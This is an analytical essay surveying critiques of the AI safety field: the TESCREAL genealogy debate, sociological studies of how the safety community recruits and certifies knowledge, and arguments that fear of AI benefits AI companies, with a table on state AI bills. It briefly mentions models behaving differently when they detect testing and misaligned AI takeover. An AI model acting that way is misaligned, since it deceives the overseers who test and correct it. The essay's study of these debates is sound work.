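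In the 2026 essay, Torres compares Yudkowsky with Gil Verdon, a leading accelerationist who posts as Beff Jezos. Both want superintelligent machines to spread from Earth and capture the energy of the stars. Verdon would accept any conscious successor to humanity, while Yudkowsky wants the successor to share human values. Torres thinks this is the only significant difference between them. Yudkowsky has said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences who cared about each other and enjoyed being alive.

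These statements justify grouping the two men by their hopes for the distant future, but they are poor guides to what either wants governments to do now. Yudkowsky wants every superintelligence project shut down immediately, while Verdon wants them to move faster. Yudkowsky's position does fit the paper's historical claim, because he helped start the race he is now trying to stop.

### One creed or a common conversation

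The essayist Ozy Brennan accepts part of this analysis in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan notes that Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks slowing AI down will cause deaths, can argue only because they agree on so much. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. The term "TESCREAL" can help an outsider to Silicon Valley understand such arguments, just as a medieval peasant, who would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, might need the term "liberal democracy" to make sense of their quarrels.

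Brennan objects that Torres attributes the assumptions behind a conversation to everyone taking part in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and most people in the movement refuse to follow its thought experiments to their conclusions. Torres fears that people who count trillions of future lives will feel free to sacrifice living people. Brennan answers that philosophers in the movement treat such conclusions as paradoxes to solve, and that its members talk of "getting off the crazy train", meaning abandoning an argument before it reaches a monstrous conclusion. But Brennan admits that nobody has a principled rule for when to do this. The movement therefore relies on its members' good sense, rather than their theory, to prevent such sacrifices, so Torres has some reason to worry about members who lack that sense.

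Brennan argues that the real dispute is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who thought AI was harmless would find even that risk intolerable and might want to ban air travel. In Brennan's view, longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely than climate change to kill everyone.

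That overlooks the role of philosophy in deciding whether to build AGI at all. Suppose two people agree that building it carries a 5 percent risk of extinction. One expects it to bring immortality and a civilisation among the stars, and the other expects better medicine and cheaper software. The first may think the risk worth taking, while the second would be irrational to take it. They disagree about what kind of future to aim for, which is the question Gebru and Torres want to raise.

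Torres replies that the paper never treated the seven communities as identical, and attributes the insistence that they have little in common to "the narcissism of small differences." Torres suggests that on a map of ideologies they would occupy separate places when seen up close, but almost the same place when seen from across the room. Torres also proposes, though Gebru may not agree, that a "TESCREAList" must endorse a posthuman eschatology, meaning the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species. Some effective altruists don't hold this belief, so Torres does not count them as TESCREALists.

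The test makes the label much clearer and narrower. It no longer covers someone who joined effective altruism to buy malaria nets, but it does cover a transhumanist who has never heard of the other movements. Readers of the essay asked why Torres did not simply use the existing word "transhumanism". Torres replies in the essay that only the seven names together show where the vision came from. Torres concedes that the acronym is also partly a term of abuse, since the two authors coined it for people they consider racist, sexist and dangerous. One reader objected that the essay gives many sources for the vision but none for those accusations, although the 2024 paper does offer some.

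Torres also writes, without citing a survey, that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. Another reader, who also cites no survey, guessed that transhumanists make up 5 to 10 percent of adults there and fewer than 20 percent of employees at technology companies.

### The charge of conspiracy thinking

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked the acronym in 2023, before the paper appeared, in the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and once ran the World Transhumanist Association, and Sennesh is a researcher at Vanderbilt University. They accused critics of treating several conflicting philosophies as a single reactionary plot by Silicon Valley's elite. They also wanted to reclaim futurism for the left. Hughes has long argued that governments should make enhancement technologies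 safe and available to everyone, not only the rich. The two were still making their case in November 2025, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

Torres calls the accusation of conspiracy theorizing "risible", because the paper makes a descriptive claim about which ideologies produced a worldview, and because Hughes and Sennesh had only a handful of social media posts to work from. This answers the conspiracy charge, since a conspiracy theory needs secret coordination and the paper relies on published manifestos and reported investments. Hughes and Sennesh have a better point about ideological descent. If socialists can be transhumanists, then transhumanism does not commit anyone to free markets or to contempt for the poor, and critics have to show separately that each group holds those attitudes. Torres later partly accommodates this point by placing a "libertarian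 version of transhumanism" at the centre of the bundle.

Left-wing transhumanism also raises the question of what was wrong with eugenics. If it was coercion, then an adult who chooses to take a drug to improve memory has little in common with a woman whom the state of California sterilised. Another answer is that eugenicists ranked people and wanted fewer of those they ranked low. Voluntary enhancement might repeat that wrong, since people who can afford better children may come to look down on everyone else's. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, takes a third view, that the ambition itself is the danger. The essay starts with an interview in which a columnist asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, then said yes, but added that he wanted people to be able to change "your whole body". Torres argues elsewhere that eugenicists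 wanted to perfect the species, whereas transhumanists want to leave it behind. Someone who thinks the wrong was coercion will see this as a difference of kind, because on that view leaving the species behind is wrong only if other people have no choice about joining in.

### Two hard cases

A safety researcher might reject longtermism, have no wish to colonise space or upload her mind, and work on AI because she thinks it might kill her children. By Torres's test she would not be a TESCREAList. She would probably still use terms that the movement made popular, such as "alignment", and Open Philanthropy might have paid for her doctorate. The genealogy therefore helps explain how her field came to exist, but not why she works in it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, came to the subject late and from outside the movement. Torres, writing in Truthdig, regretted that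 they had "jumped on the 'AI doomer' bandwagon", which implies that they had not been on it before.

She is a counterexample to the broader claim that some readers have drawn from the paper, but not to the paper itself, which concerns the race to build AGI and allows for exceptions. Bristow and colleagues found that some people in AI ethics trace all concern about alignment to eugenics, and that some think the bundle's influence undermines the field's moral and intellectual legitimacy. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI safety, likewise presents the bundle as the intellectual root of the "AI safety movement". It draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter to argue that the humanity this movement wants to save leaves out Black and marginalised people. That may be a fair criticism of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's 2003 essay on the value of the far future, but applying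 it to a researcher who has never accepted Bostrom's conclusions would require new evidence.

Accelerationists who dismiss existential risk are a harder case for the paper. Verdon fits its argument, since he wants conscious machines to inherit the universe. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter in 2023 (Torres, 2023, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*), though he later removed the word and had probably meant it as a joke. But many people who want faster AI have more ordinary hopes, such as profit, cheaper medicine or a military advantage. A chief executive who thinks both paradise and doom are nonsense can still spend billions on AI because a competitor is doing so.

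Torres claims that nobody can fully explain the race's origins or its continued advance without all seven ideologies. The claim is convincing for the origins, because the same few people were involved in one founding after another. It is less convincing for the continued advance. Microsoft's reported investment of $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 followed the success of ChatGPT, which had gained 100 million users in two months, and that growth would have appealed to an investor who held none of the ideologies.

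### From ancestry to judgement

A critic who concluded from this history that AI is not dangerous would commit the genetic fallacy, and someone could make the same mistake about the critics' claims. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's language about millenarian movements to Christian theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if that account is right, it is not evidence about whether Thiel funded DeepMind.

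Gebru and Torres mostly avoid the fallacy, because their main conclusion is about why people are building AGI, and the history of a motive is good evidence about it. The risk grows as other people reuse the argument. In September 2026, Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy, used it in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) to warn officials about the "Cult of AI" of its title. She started from the June stock market flotation of Musk's company SpaceX, which had rested partly on the claim that the AI industry would soon create superhuman intelligence. Colleagues had told her that the acronym put them off, and she was happy to use other words. She combined the TESCREAL bundle with the "Dark Enlightenment", an anti-democratic current in Silicon Valley, and called the result technofascism.

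Maréchal has a strong point about disclosure. If a company asks the public for money based on a prediction, investors and legislators ought to know what its leaders hope will follow, including any hope that machines will succeed us. She also complains that official circles treat conclusions "rooted in these beliefs" as settled fact, including the idea that AI will transform work and politics. Here she gives too much weight to where the ideas came from. Economists can measure AI's effect on employment without reading Bostrom, and an official might have reached the same conclusion from their figures.

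Her use of the word "cult" resembles a criticism from the right. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, Sammons (2026) told readers of the Catholic magazine Crisis that the movement was a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". Brennan had already answered that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in doing so.

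The genealogy is most useful when it leads readers to re-examine the terms that AI safety inherited. "Humanity's potential", for example, came with Bostrom's picture of a technologically mature future, though the phrase sounds neutral. In Truthdig, Torres points out that the literature on this future contains almost nothing about what Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want from it, and seldom covers other animals except on the question, raised by MacAskill, of whether wild animals might be better off not existing. A safety researcher can take that criticism seriously and still work on extinction risk.

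Torres treats the likelihood of extinction as a separate question, and it can be debated without reference to Galton. In the same essay, Torres examines scenarios that Bostrom and Yudkowsky have offered, including self-replicating weapons and an engineered infection that makes people suggestible, and finds no plausible account of how an AGI could kill every person on Earth. Torres adds that if the answer is that a superintelligence would do something beyond our understanding, nobody can say anything sensible about the result, reassuring or otherwise. A safety researcher could reply that one can expect to lose to a chess champion without predicting the moves.

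## The science and technology studies critique of how AI safety makes knowledge

Other critics have studied AI safety much as sociologists study physics or biology, by looking at how its members recruit newcomers, settle arguments and decide what counts as a finding. Their work doesn't depend on any view about Galton or space settlement. They ask how people in the field became so confident, which bears more directly on whether outsiders should believe them than the field's intellectual ancestry does.

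The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina used fieldwork in two laboratories to develop the idea of an epistemic culture, the shared practices by which a community produces and certifies knowledge. The physicists spent much of their effort studying their own detector's errors, while the molecular biologists tended to respond to a failed experiment by varying the procedure until something worked. Both groups produced sound science, so saying that a field has an epistemic culture is not a criticism of it.

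An epistemic community is a network of experts whom policymakers listen to. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) quotes the standard definition, which requires "recognised expertise" in a domain and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge". The paper applies the term to AI researchers in general and suggests that their access to company leaders and politicians makes them more persuasive. Such experts may therefore owe their influence to their contacts as well as their evidence.

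### Four places where AI safety recruits and certifies

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying how people in AI safety build and maintain their community. Their paper, "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", appeared in First Monday in 2024, in the same special issue as "The TESCREAL Bundle". Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that they started with Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and the work it paid for. They then analysed web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a coherent epistemic community with its own values and methods.

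The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of her subject. She joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and decides to make AI risk her career. She takes a job building language models and, in her spare time, reads forum posts on how to make them safer. Real students can get similar guidance from 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of effective altruism and ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Ahmed recalled that its early message was that everybody was working on ethics and nobody on extinction. Its job board now includes posts at AI companies and in the British government.

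Forums also help certify claims. Researchers post work there without peer review, and readers who feel time is short build on it immediately. Ahmed thought most of the people she interviewed were earnest, and that many were looking for somewhere to discuss these ideas without embarrassment. Some wore effective altruist merchandise while telling her they did not agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

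People inside the field worry about this too. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes newcomers who skim the readings, notice they are confused, and believe the conclusions anyway. *Now What?*, a post on LessWrong, pokes fun at the "pyramid scheme" argument that anyone who recruits two people has doubled their impact. Nobody would do the research if everyone followed that argument.

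By 2021, when *AI Development for the Public Interest* was published, forecasting had become common in AI safety. A forecast turns a judgement into a number that journalists and officials can repeat without the reasoning behind it. Ahmed gives the example of the community's polling organisations, whose surveys give the press figures for how much of the public thinks AI will kill everyone. In Hendrix (2024), part of *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the host recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer had asked guests in turn at a meeting on AI policy for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability of catastrophe.

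Researchers on existential risk had already found fault with such numbers. Beard (2020) reviewed methods for estimating the chance of a global catastrophe and found that the field often repeated figures from poor applications of a method when better applications existed. Ord, whose one-in-ten estimate is probably the best known, openly acknowledged the uncertainty, writing that AI was "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book", though the number has been repeated much more widely than the caveat. Forecasters can also answer that a prediction with a date and a probability gives critics something to check, which a vague warning does not.

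Ahmed argues that the goal of the research itself is too loose for anyone to tell when it has succeeded. Engineers can test whether an aircraft is safe for a particular use, but there is no agreed measure of progress towards "alignment". She accepts that the field produces useful work, such as attempts to watermark chatbot output so that readers can tell a machine wrote it, but doubts that such work needs a story about saving the future. A safety researcher might reply that the story explains why anyone chose the problem, and that a watermark works equally well whatever its inventor believes.

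Grants bring in people who have no interest in the story. The Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and according to Ahmed they regarded the money as just another grant. After Ahmed presented the study at Princeton, the psychologist Molly Crockett asked whether the community disclosed its funding, as researchers paid by the tobacco industry are supposed to. Ahmed answered that she and her colleagues had seen the opposite, with forum users advising each other not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. This is the most damaging of her observations, although we can't tell from it how many projects followed that advice. Readers who don't know that several sources share a funder may think those sources reached the same opinion independently.

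Prize competitions can recruit people and certify ideas at the same time. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its mind about AI. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund* (2022), a podcast episode by critics of the industry, criticised the contest in detail days before FTX collapsed. A sceptic could win by persuading the fund that it had greatly overestimated the danger, which is a risk few funders would take. But the fund chose the question and wanted answers in the form of probabilities, so a critic who thought those probabilities meaningless had no way to enter. A smaller competition that year rewarded persuasion for one side only, offering $20,000 for compelling arguments in favour of AI safety.

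### Narrow values and dependent critics

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had made some of these complaints earlier, while working on existential risk themselves, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they called the field's methods unfit for purpose and possibly harmful. They thought the subject vital and wanted researchers to study it better.

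Cremer and Kemp's main target was what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which defines existential risk by the loss of vast future value. In the version they published in 2024, they objected that its utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions are "not representative of the values of most human beings", though the field claims to speak for humanity. They also argued that the approach suits the interests of elites who are adding to the risk. People who accept its definition may come to support extraordinary measures to prevent a catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp argued that the field had failed to assess the danger of those measures.

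The critics' democratic argument is strong on which future to aim for. It is weaker on how likely AI is to kill people, because a more representative group of researchers would still need evidence, which a vote would not supply. Greater variety could help indirectly, by bringing in people who would notice mistakes that current researchers miss.

Cremer and Kemp also said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether the paper should be published, and whether it would lead effective altruist funders to stop supporting them or their institutions. This is their own account, and the fear of losing a grant is not the same as losing one. Still, fear is enough to keep a junior researcher quiet, and nobody can count the papers that it prevented. A 2024 anthology of research on global risk included their paper, so the field did not suppress it.

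### Who decides what counts as safety

By the summer of 2023, governments were spending public money on AI safety, and Britain had just put £100 million into a new taskforce. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in the journal *Science*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, asked who would decide what "AI safety" meant. They pointed out that large companies were reported to be investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. If officials took their idea of safety from the companies and from a young technical field, they would pay for what those groups already knew how to do.

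Lazar and Nelson wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats an AI system as part of a larger arrangement that includes its users, its owners and the institutions around them. For example, a chatbot might pass every laboratory test and still injure patients because an understaffed hospital relies on it too much. They held that only such an approach could limit either the present or the future dangers of advanced AI. It would still require technical work, such as finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects that engineers are testing it.

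Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, objected to widening the meaning of "AI safety". In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, he said that "the purposeful confusion of terms here is totally absurd". He thought that preventing the end of civilisation had nothing to do with whether an image generator showed enough women in headscarves. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad meaning, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They acknowledge that many safety researchers and organisations do not use the term this way.

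Solana is right that the problems differ, and a government that funds "safety" ought to say which it means. But a single word can cover different dangers, as "road safety" covers both drunk drivers and bad bridges, and the word doesn't settle which should get the money. Lazar tried to bring the researchers together at a meeting in California in November 2023, which Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes. Safety researchers met specialists in fairness and accountability there. An account by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society noted that much work on AI safety still left out community advocacy groups, who may know things about the technology's effects that neither group of academics knows.

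More recently, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the literature on existential risk from AI for unstated assumptions that come before any definition. They concluded that the literature's tendency to speculate hinders regulation of the harm AI does now. They want researchers to stop starting from the worst possible outcome and to study how societies are putting AI to use, because any future with AI has to develop from that use. AI companies make this harder because they have long overpromised and borrow freely from science fiction, so outsiders can find it difficult to tell forecasts from advertising.

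Safety engineers, however, deliberately start from the worst outcome. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives the example of commercial aviation, where designers aim to keep the chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Average performance can be excellent even when a rare failure would kill everyone on board. Navaie admits that nobody could calculate such a figure for advanced AI, which has no comparable record of past failures. Bareis and colleagues therefore have a stronger case when they ask for the missing steps between today's systems and the catastrophe than when they ask researchers to turn their attention away from the catastrophe.

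### The missing comparison group

Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and left out AI ethics. Their paper can therefore show that AI safety recruits students, circulates a canon of books and rewards agreement, but not that it does so more than other fields. Economics also has textbooks, fellowships and prizes, and most academics owe their careers to older academics who shared their interests.

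The field's critics do much the same. *Abstracted Away* (2026) began with researchers who felt alienated among computer scientists, looked for mentors with similar experiences, and found a community of critical scholars around Stanford's education school. One of them hosted a session there to discuss "The TESCREAL Bundle", and the conversation afterwards led to the paper. Apart from what they read, their story could be that of Ahmed's imagined student.

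The special issue that carried Ahmed's study also had an unusual review process. Jenna Burrell, who edited it with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf said that reviewers elsewhere had previously objected when the authors wrote about power, and that the two editors had wanted a more supportive process. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science. Safety researchers once gave a similar reason for setting up their own forums, which was that established reviewers would not take the subject seriously. Both groups may have good reasons, but they lose the readers most likely to object.

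*Whose Safety?* compares published papers in the two fields, recording the evidence used in each of 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers from 2020 to 2025.

| Finding in *Whose Safety?* | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|
| Rely on automated metrics (ethics papers: 68.5%) | 93.8% |
| Analyse the inner workings of models | 37.6% |
| Design attacks on models | 21.4% |
| Study people | about 1% |
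| Draw on systems in actual use | 0.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% |

These figures support Lazar and Nelson, since safety researchers who measure only models will learn little about the hospital. They also support Ahmed's impression of a gap between the field's story and its daily work, because the catastrophes it warns about in public hardly appear in its published papers. They fit less well with the claim that the field avoids peer review. About 97 percent of the safety papers appeared at ordinary conferences on machine learning and language processing, though a count of conference papers misses work that stayed on the forums. Automated metrics are also normal at those conferences, so we would need a third group, of machine-learning papers unrelated to safety, to tell whether the narrowness comes from AI safety or from computer science.

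Not everyone accepts that the community is coherent. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 safety experts how human-level AI might arrive, how it might go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more disputed such views than the interviewer had expected, and the field seemed more divided than an outsider might think. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* compares the community to play-doh shaped by whoever held it last.

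Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and their disagreements do not refute Ahmed. The physicists Knorr Cetina studied argued constantly but agreed on what would settle an argument. Similarly, two safety researchers can give probabilities of doom that differ tenfold while both assuming that a probability is the right kind of answer. But the interviews do weaken any critique that treats the field as having a single set of conclusions.

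### Working outside the university

*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, largely concedes that the field is insular. It argues that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and so escaped academia's baggage, "and, perhaps, some of its strengths". They had reasons to work outside academia, since academic publishing is slow and most academics once considered the subject very fringe. Universities have also lost access to the most advanced models. Less than a decade ago, a laboratory could train a language model on a handful of graphics chips. But the breakthrough that led to GPT came from OpenAI in 2018, and researchers who wanted to study the newest systems increasingly had to work with the companies that owned them.

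These reasons explain why people left, but leaving still had a drawback. According to *Disciplined iconoclasm*, the philosopher David Thorstad has defended academic publishing for the scrutiny it gives to ideas that might otherwise circulate only on blogs and forums. Forum readers chose to be there, and few of them will object to an assumption they all share, though they can be harsh about a bad argument. A journal editor can send the paper to someone who thinks the whole subject is misconceived.

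Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting, has considered whether scientific consensus can form fast enough to be useful. She compares science to the courts, whose cautious rules sometimes produce wrong verdicts. She thinks that getting rid of those rules would probably not make justice quick and reliable, and would make it easier for the state to punish people it finds inconvenient. She hopes instead that AI will speed up scientific consensus along with everything else. Her argument gives safety researchers a reason to want faster review, but not to skip it.

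Navaie tried to measure how much checking the field does by searching ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the central claim. None mentioned one. Nine did discuss their own limitations in substance, which counts against the idea that alignment researchers are blind to doubt. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite independent checks could be as high as 27.8 percent, and Navaie coded all ten himself. The standard is also hard to meet, since other people can seldom replicate a result before it is announced. A better test would be to look for independent checks of the same papers two years later, and to do the same for ten papers from another branch of AI.

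### From description to reliability

A description of how a community works can change how much weight its agreement deserves, even without a comparison group. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum user aog finds views on AGI "suspiciously correlated", as if people had picked them up from friends and popular writing instead of working them out. The user adds that this is not unique to AGI.

Averaging many forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. The average of a hundred forecasters is then about as reliable as that of nine independent ones when *r* is 0.1, and that of two when *r* is 0.5. These values are only illustrations, because nobody has measured *r* for AI safety, but they show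 why a shared reading list and a shared funder are relevant even when everyone involved is honest and clever.

The formula concerns errors, however, and people may also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. Astronomers' eclipse predictions are almost perfectly correlated, and we trust them because the eclipses happen on time. Ahmed's observations don't show which kind of agreement AI safety has. They also don't establish the influence that some later readers attribute to the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites her study as an account of the culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking, but the study describes how the community spreads its ideas and doesn't measure what officials would have done without it.

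The community's own forecasts will provide part of the answer. In 2024, Ahmed told Overthink that she was curious what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say when the time was up, and whether they would have a new excuse. The earliest of those deadlines is 2027.

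## The political economy critique: does fear of AI serve AI companies?

Many of the loudest warnings about superhuman AI come from the companies trying to build it. Ahmed and her colleagues studied how a community of researchers came to believe such warnings. Critics in political economy, the study of how money and political power shape each other, ask who profits when the public believes the warnings too. Their objection is about the warnings' effects, so it can hold even if every executive who issues one is sincere.

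The claim that fear serves AI companies is too vague to test as it stands. Critics have at least four mechanisms in mind, and each would produce different evidence.

### Four ways a warning could pay

One way fear of AI could serve AI companies is as advertising. When a company warns that its product might overpower humanity, it also tells investors that the product is very powerful. If companies warn in order to advertise, we would expect them to time their warnings to suit launches and share sales, and to stop when fear starts to cost them money. We would also expect them to be more willing to warn of grand future dangers than to admit that their current product cannot do a job a customer wants done.

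A warning can also lead to rules that large firms can afford and small ones cannot. In the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Large firms gain an advantage over small ones when compliance has a fixed cost. Suppose a safety law costs each company $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $10 million spends half. If this is why companies warn about AI, the largest should support safety laws, their small rivals should oppose them, and the laws should apply to both.

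In Gebru's version of the capture charge, companies make voluntary promises in order to avoid existing liability law. If she is right, we would expect companies to sign pledges, resist binding duties and ask legislators to limit lawsuits.

Finally, a warning can make the people who issue it seem indispensable. If superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, the only open question is who builds it, and a company that sounds frightened looks like a safe choice. Such a company has an incentive to describe the technology as inevitable, present itself as more responsible than its rivals, and keep building.

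These mechanisms can lead companies to make opposite requests. A company might ask legislators for a binding law because it wants costly rules, or ask them not to pass one because it wants to regulate itself. A critic who counts both requests as proof of the same strategy makes the charge impossible to refute.

### One premise, opposite conclusions

In the Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues from the left that executives who warn of catastrophe have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that conveniently requires "massive capital investment, minimal regulation and concentrated decision-making authority". He thinks the story also supports share valuations, because investors stop asking about ordinary profits when a firm may be building the last invention humanity will ever need. In his view, calling the technology inevitable hides the fact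 that executives and their investors are choosing to build it.

O'Sullivan's best evidence is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. O'Sullivan concludes that companies drop the language of superintelligence when it conflicts with capital. The episode shows that investors and staff could overpower a board whose formal duty was to humanity. It is weaker evidence that fear is a business strategy, because the board's stated complaint was about Altman's candour, not extinction.

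He also finds it convenient that forecasters have so long placed human-level AI five to twenty years away, which is near enough to justify investment but far enough to postpone accountability. That criticism fits 2026 less well, because Coxon reported that some people who build AI fear for human life by the end of this decade, soon enough for them to be embarrassed if they are wrong.

The AI Now Institute makes a similar argument in *Artificial Power*, its 2025 report on the industry. It treats AGI as a myth that shuts down debate about other concerns, because job losses and electricity use seem minor beside a machine that is expected to solve every problem. It proposes curbing the companies' power through competition law, privacy law and organised labour.

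The industry's own version of this critique is at least as old as *Artificial Power*. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported Sunday closing laws for liquor shops because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. Andreessen cast AI safety researchers as the Baptists and executives who wanted protection from competitors as the bootleggers.

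David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, brought this argument into government in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay about his fear of systems that "we do not fully understand". Sacks accused the company of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He said that a patchwork of state laws would hurt start-ups and help China. A month later, he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said effective altruist billionaires had funded with $1 billion (Fortune, 2025).

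In September 2026, six days after Coxon resigned, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, extended the criticism to the effective altruism movement. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) called effective altruists "the Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age". Lenin's vanguard was a small group of revolutionaries who believed their insight into the future entitled them to command everyone else. Sankar wrote that the movement wanted to "restrict your access to the most important technology of the 21st century".

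O'Sullivan makes much the same argument. He complains that the public has conceded that "a small group of technologists should determine our future". Both men believe that a self-appointed elite is using a frightening prophecy to take control of a technology that belongs to everyone. O'Sullivan concludes that workers and citizens' assemblies should have authority over AI and that developers should have to show a product is safe before releasing it, while Sankar and Sacks conclude that government should leave developers alone. Which conclusion follows from the shared premise depends on whether regulation would restrain the powerful or entrench them.

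In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argues from inside the debate about catastrophe that effective altruists have grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams wants "humanists" to lead the opposition instead. Someone can therefore accept much of the political economy critique and still think that superintelligence is dangerous.

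Several of the critics on the right have money at stake. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that would have to obey new rules. Palantir sells AI platforms to the armed forces, so a supplier's limits on military use cause it trouble, although *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Palantir and Anthropic still work together. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, has warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He has invested in Anthropic, so he stands to gain from that outcome, but he has also given money to a political committee that fights such rules.

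Anthropic's defenders have interests too. Reid Hoffman, who called the company "one of the good guys" after Sacks attacked it, is a partner at a firm that has invested in it. Almost everyone involved would gain from being believed, so the companies' actions are better evidence than anyone's claims about their motives.

### Who backed the state laws

The clearest example of a leading company asking for costly rules came in May 2023, when Altman told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. Licences are a classic barrier to competitors, though Altman also said the rules should spare small companies and open-source developers. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay from that period, argued that the regulations Altman and Mark Zuckerberg sought would be expensive to comply with and protect the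 leading firms' market position. But the essay also noted that large American companies were pleading with European legislators to exempt their general-purpose models from the tightest rules. By May 2025, Altman was telling the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

A company seeking regulatory capture probably would not abandon the licence proposal just as it gained influence in Washington. It seems more likely that the company welcomed regulation in principle and resisted it once legislators started to write it. Three state bills provide more detailed evidence.

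| Bill | Main duties | Where companies stood | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Test models that cost over $100 million to train, write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously in favour after amendments; Musk in favour | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted federal or European commitments to count instead | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
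| RAISE Act, New York | Close to SB 53 after amendment | Clark criticised an early version as too broad; Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final one | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 |

The opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta to SB 1047 does not refute the idea that large companies want safety laws. The bill left small developers alone, so a company hoping to hold back start-ups had no reason to support it. The opposition shows only that these companies did not want rules that applied mainly to themselves.

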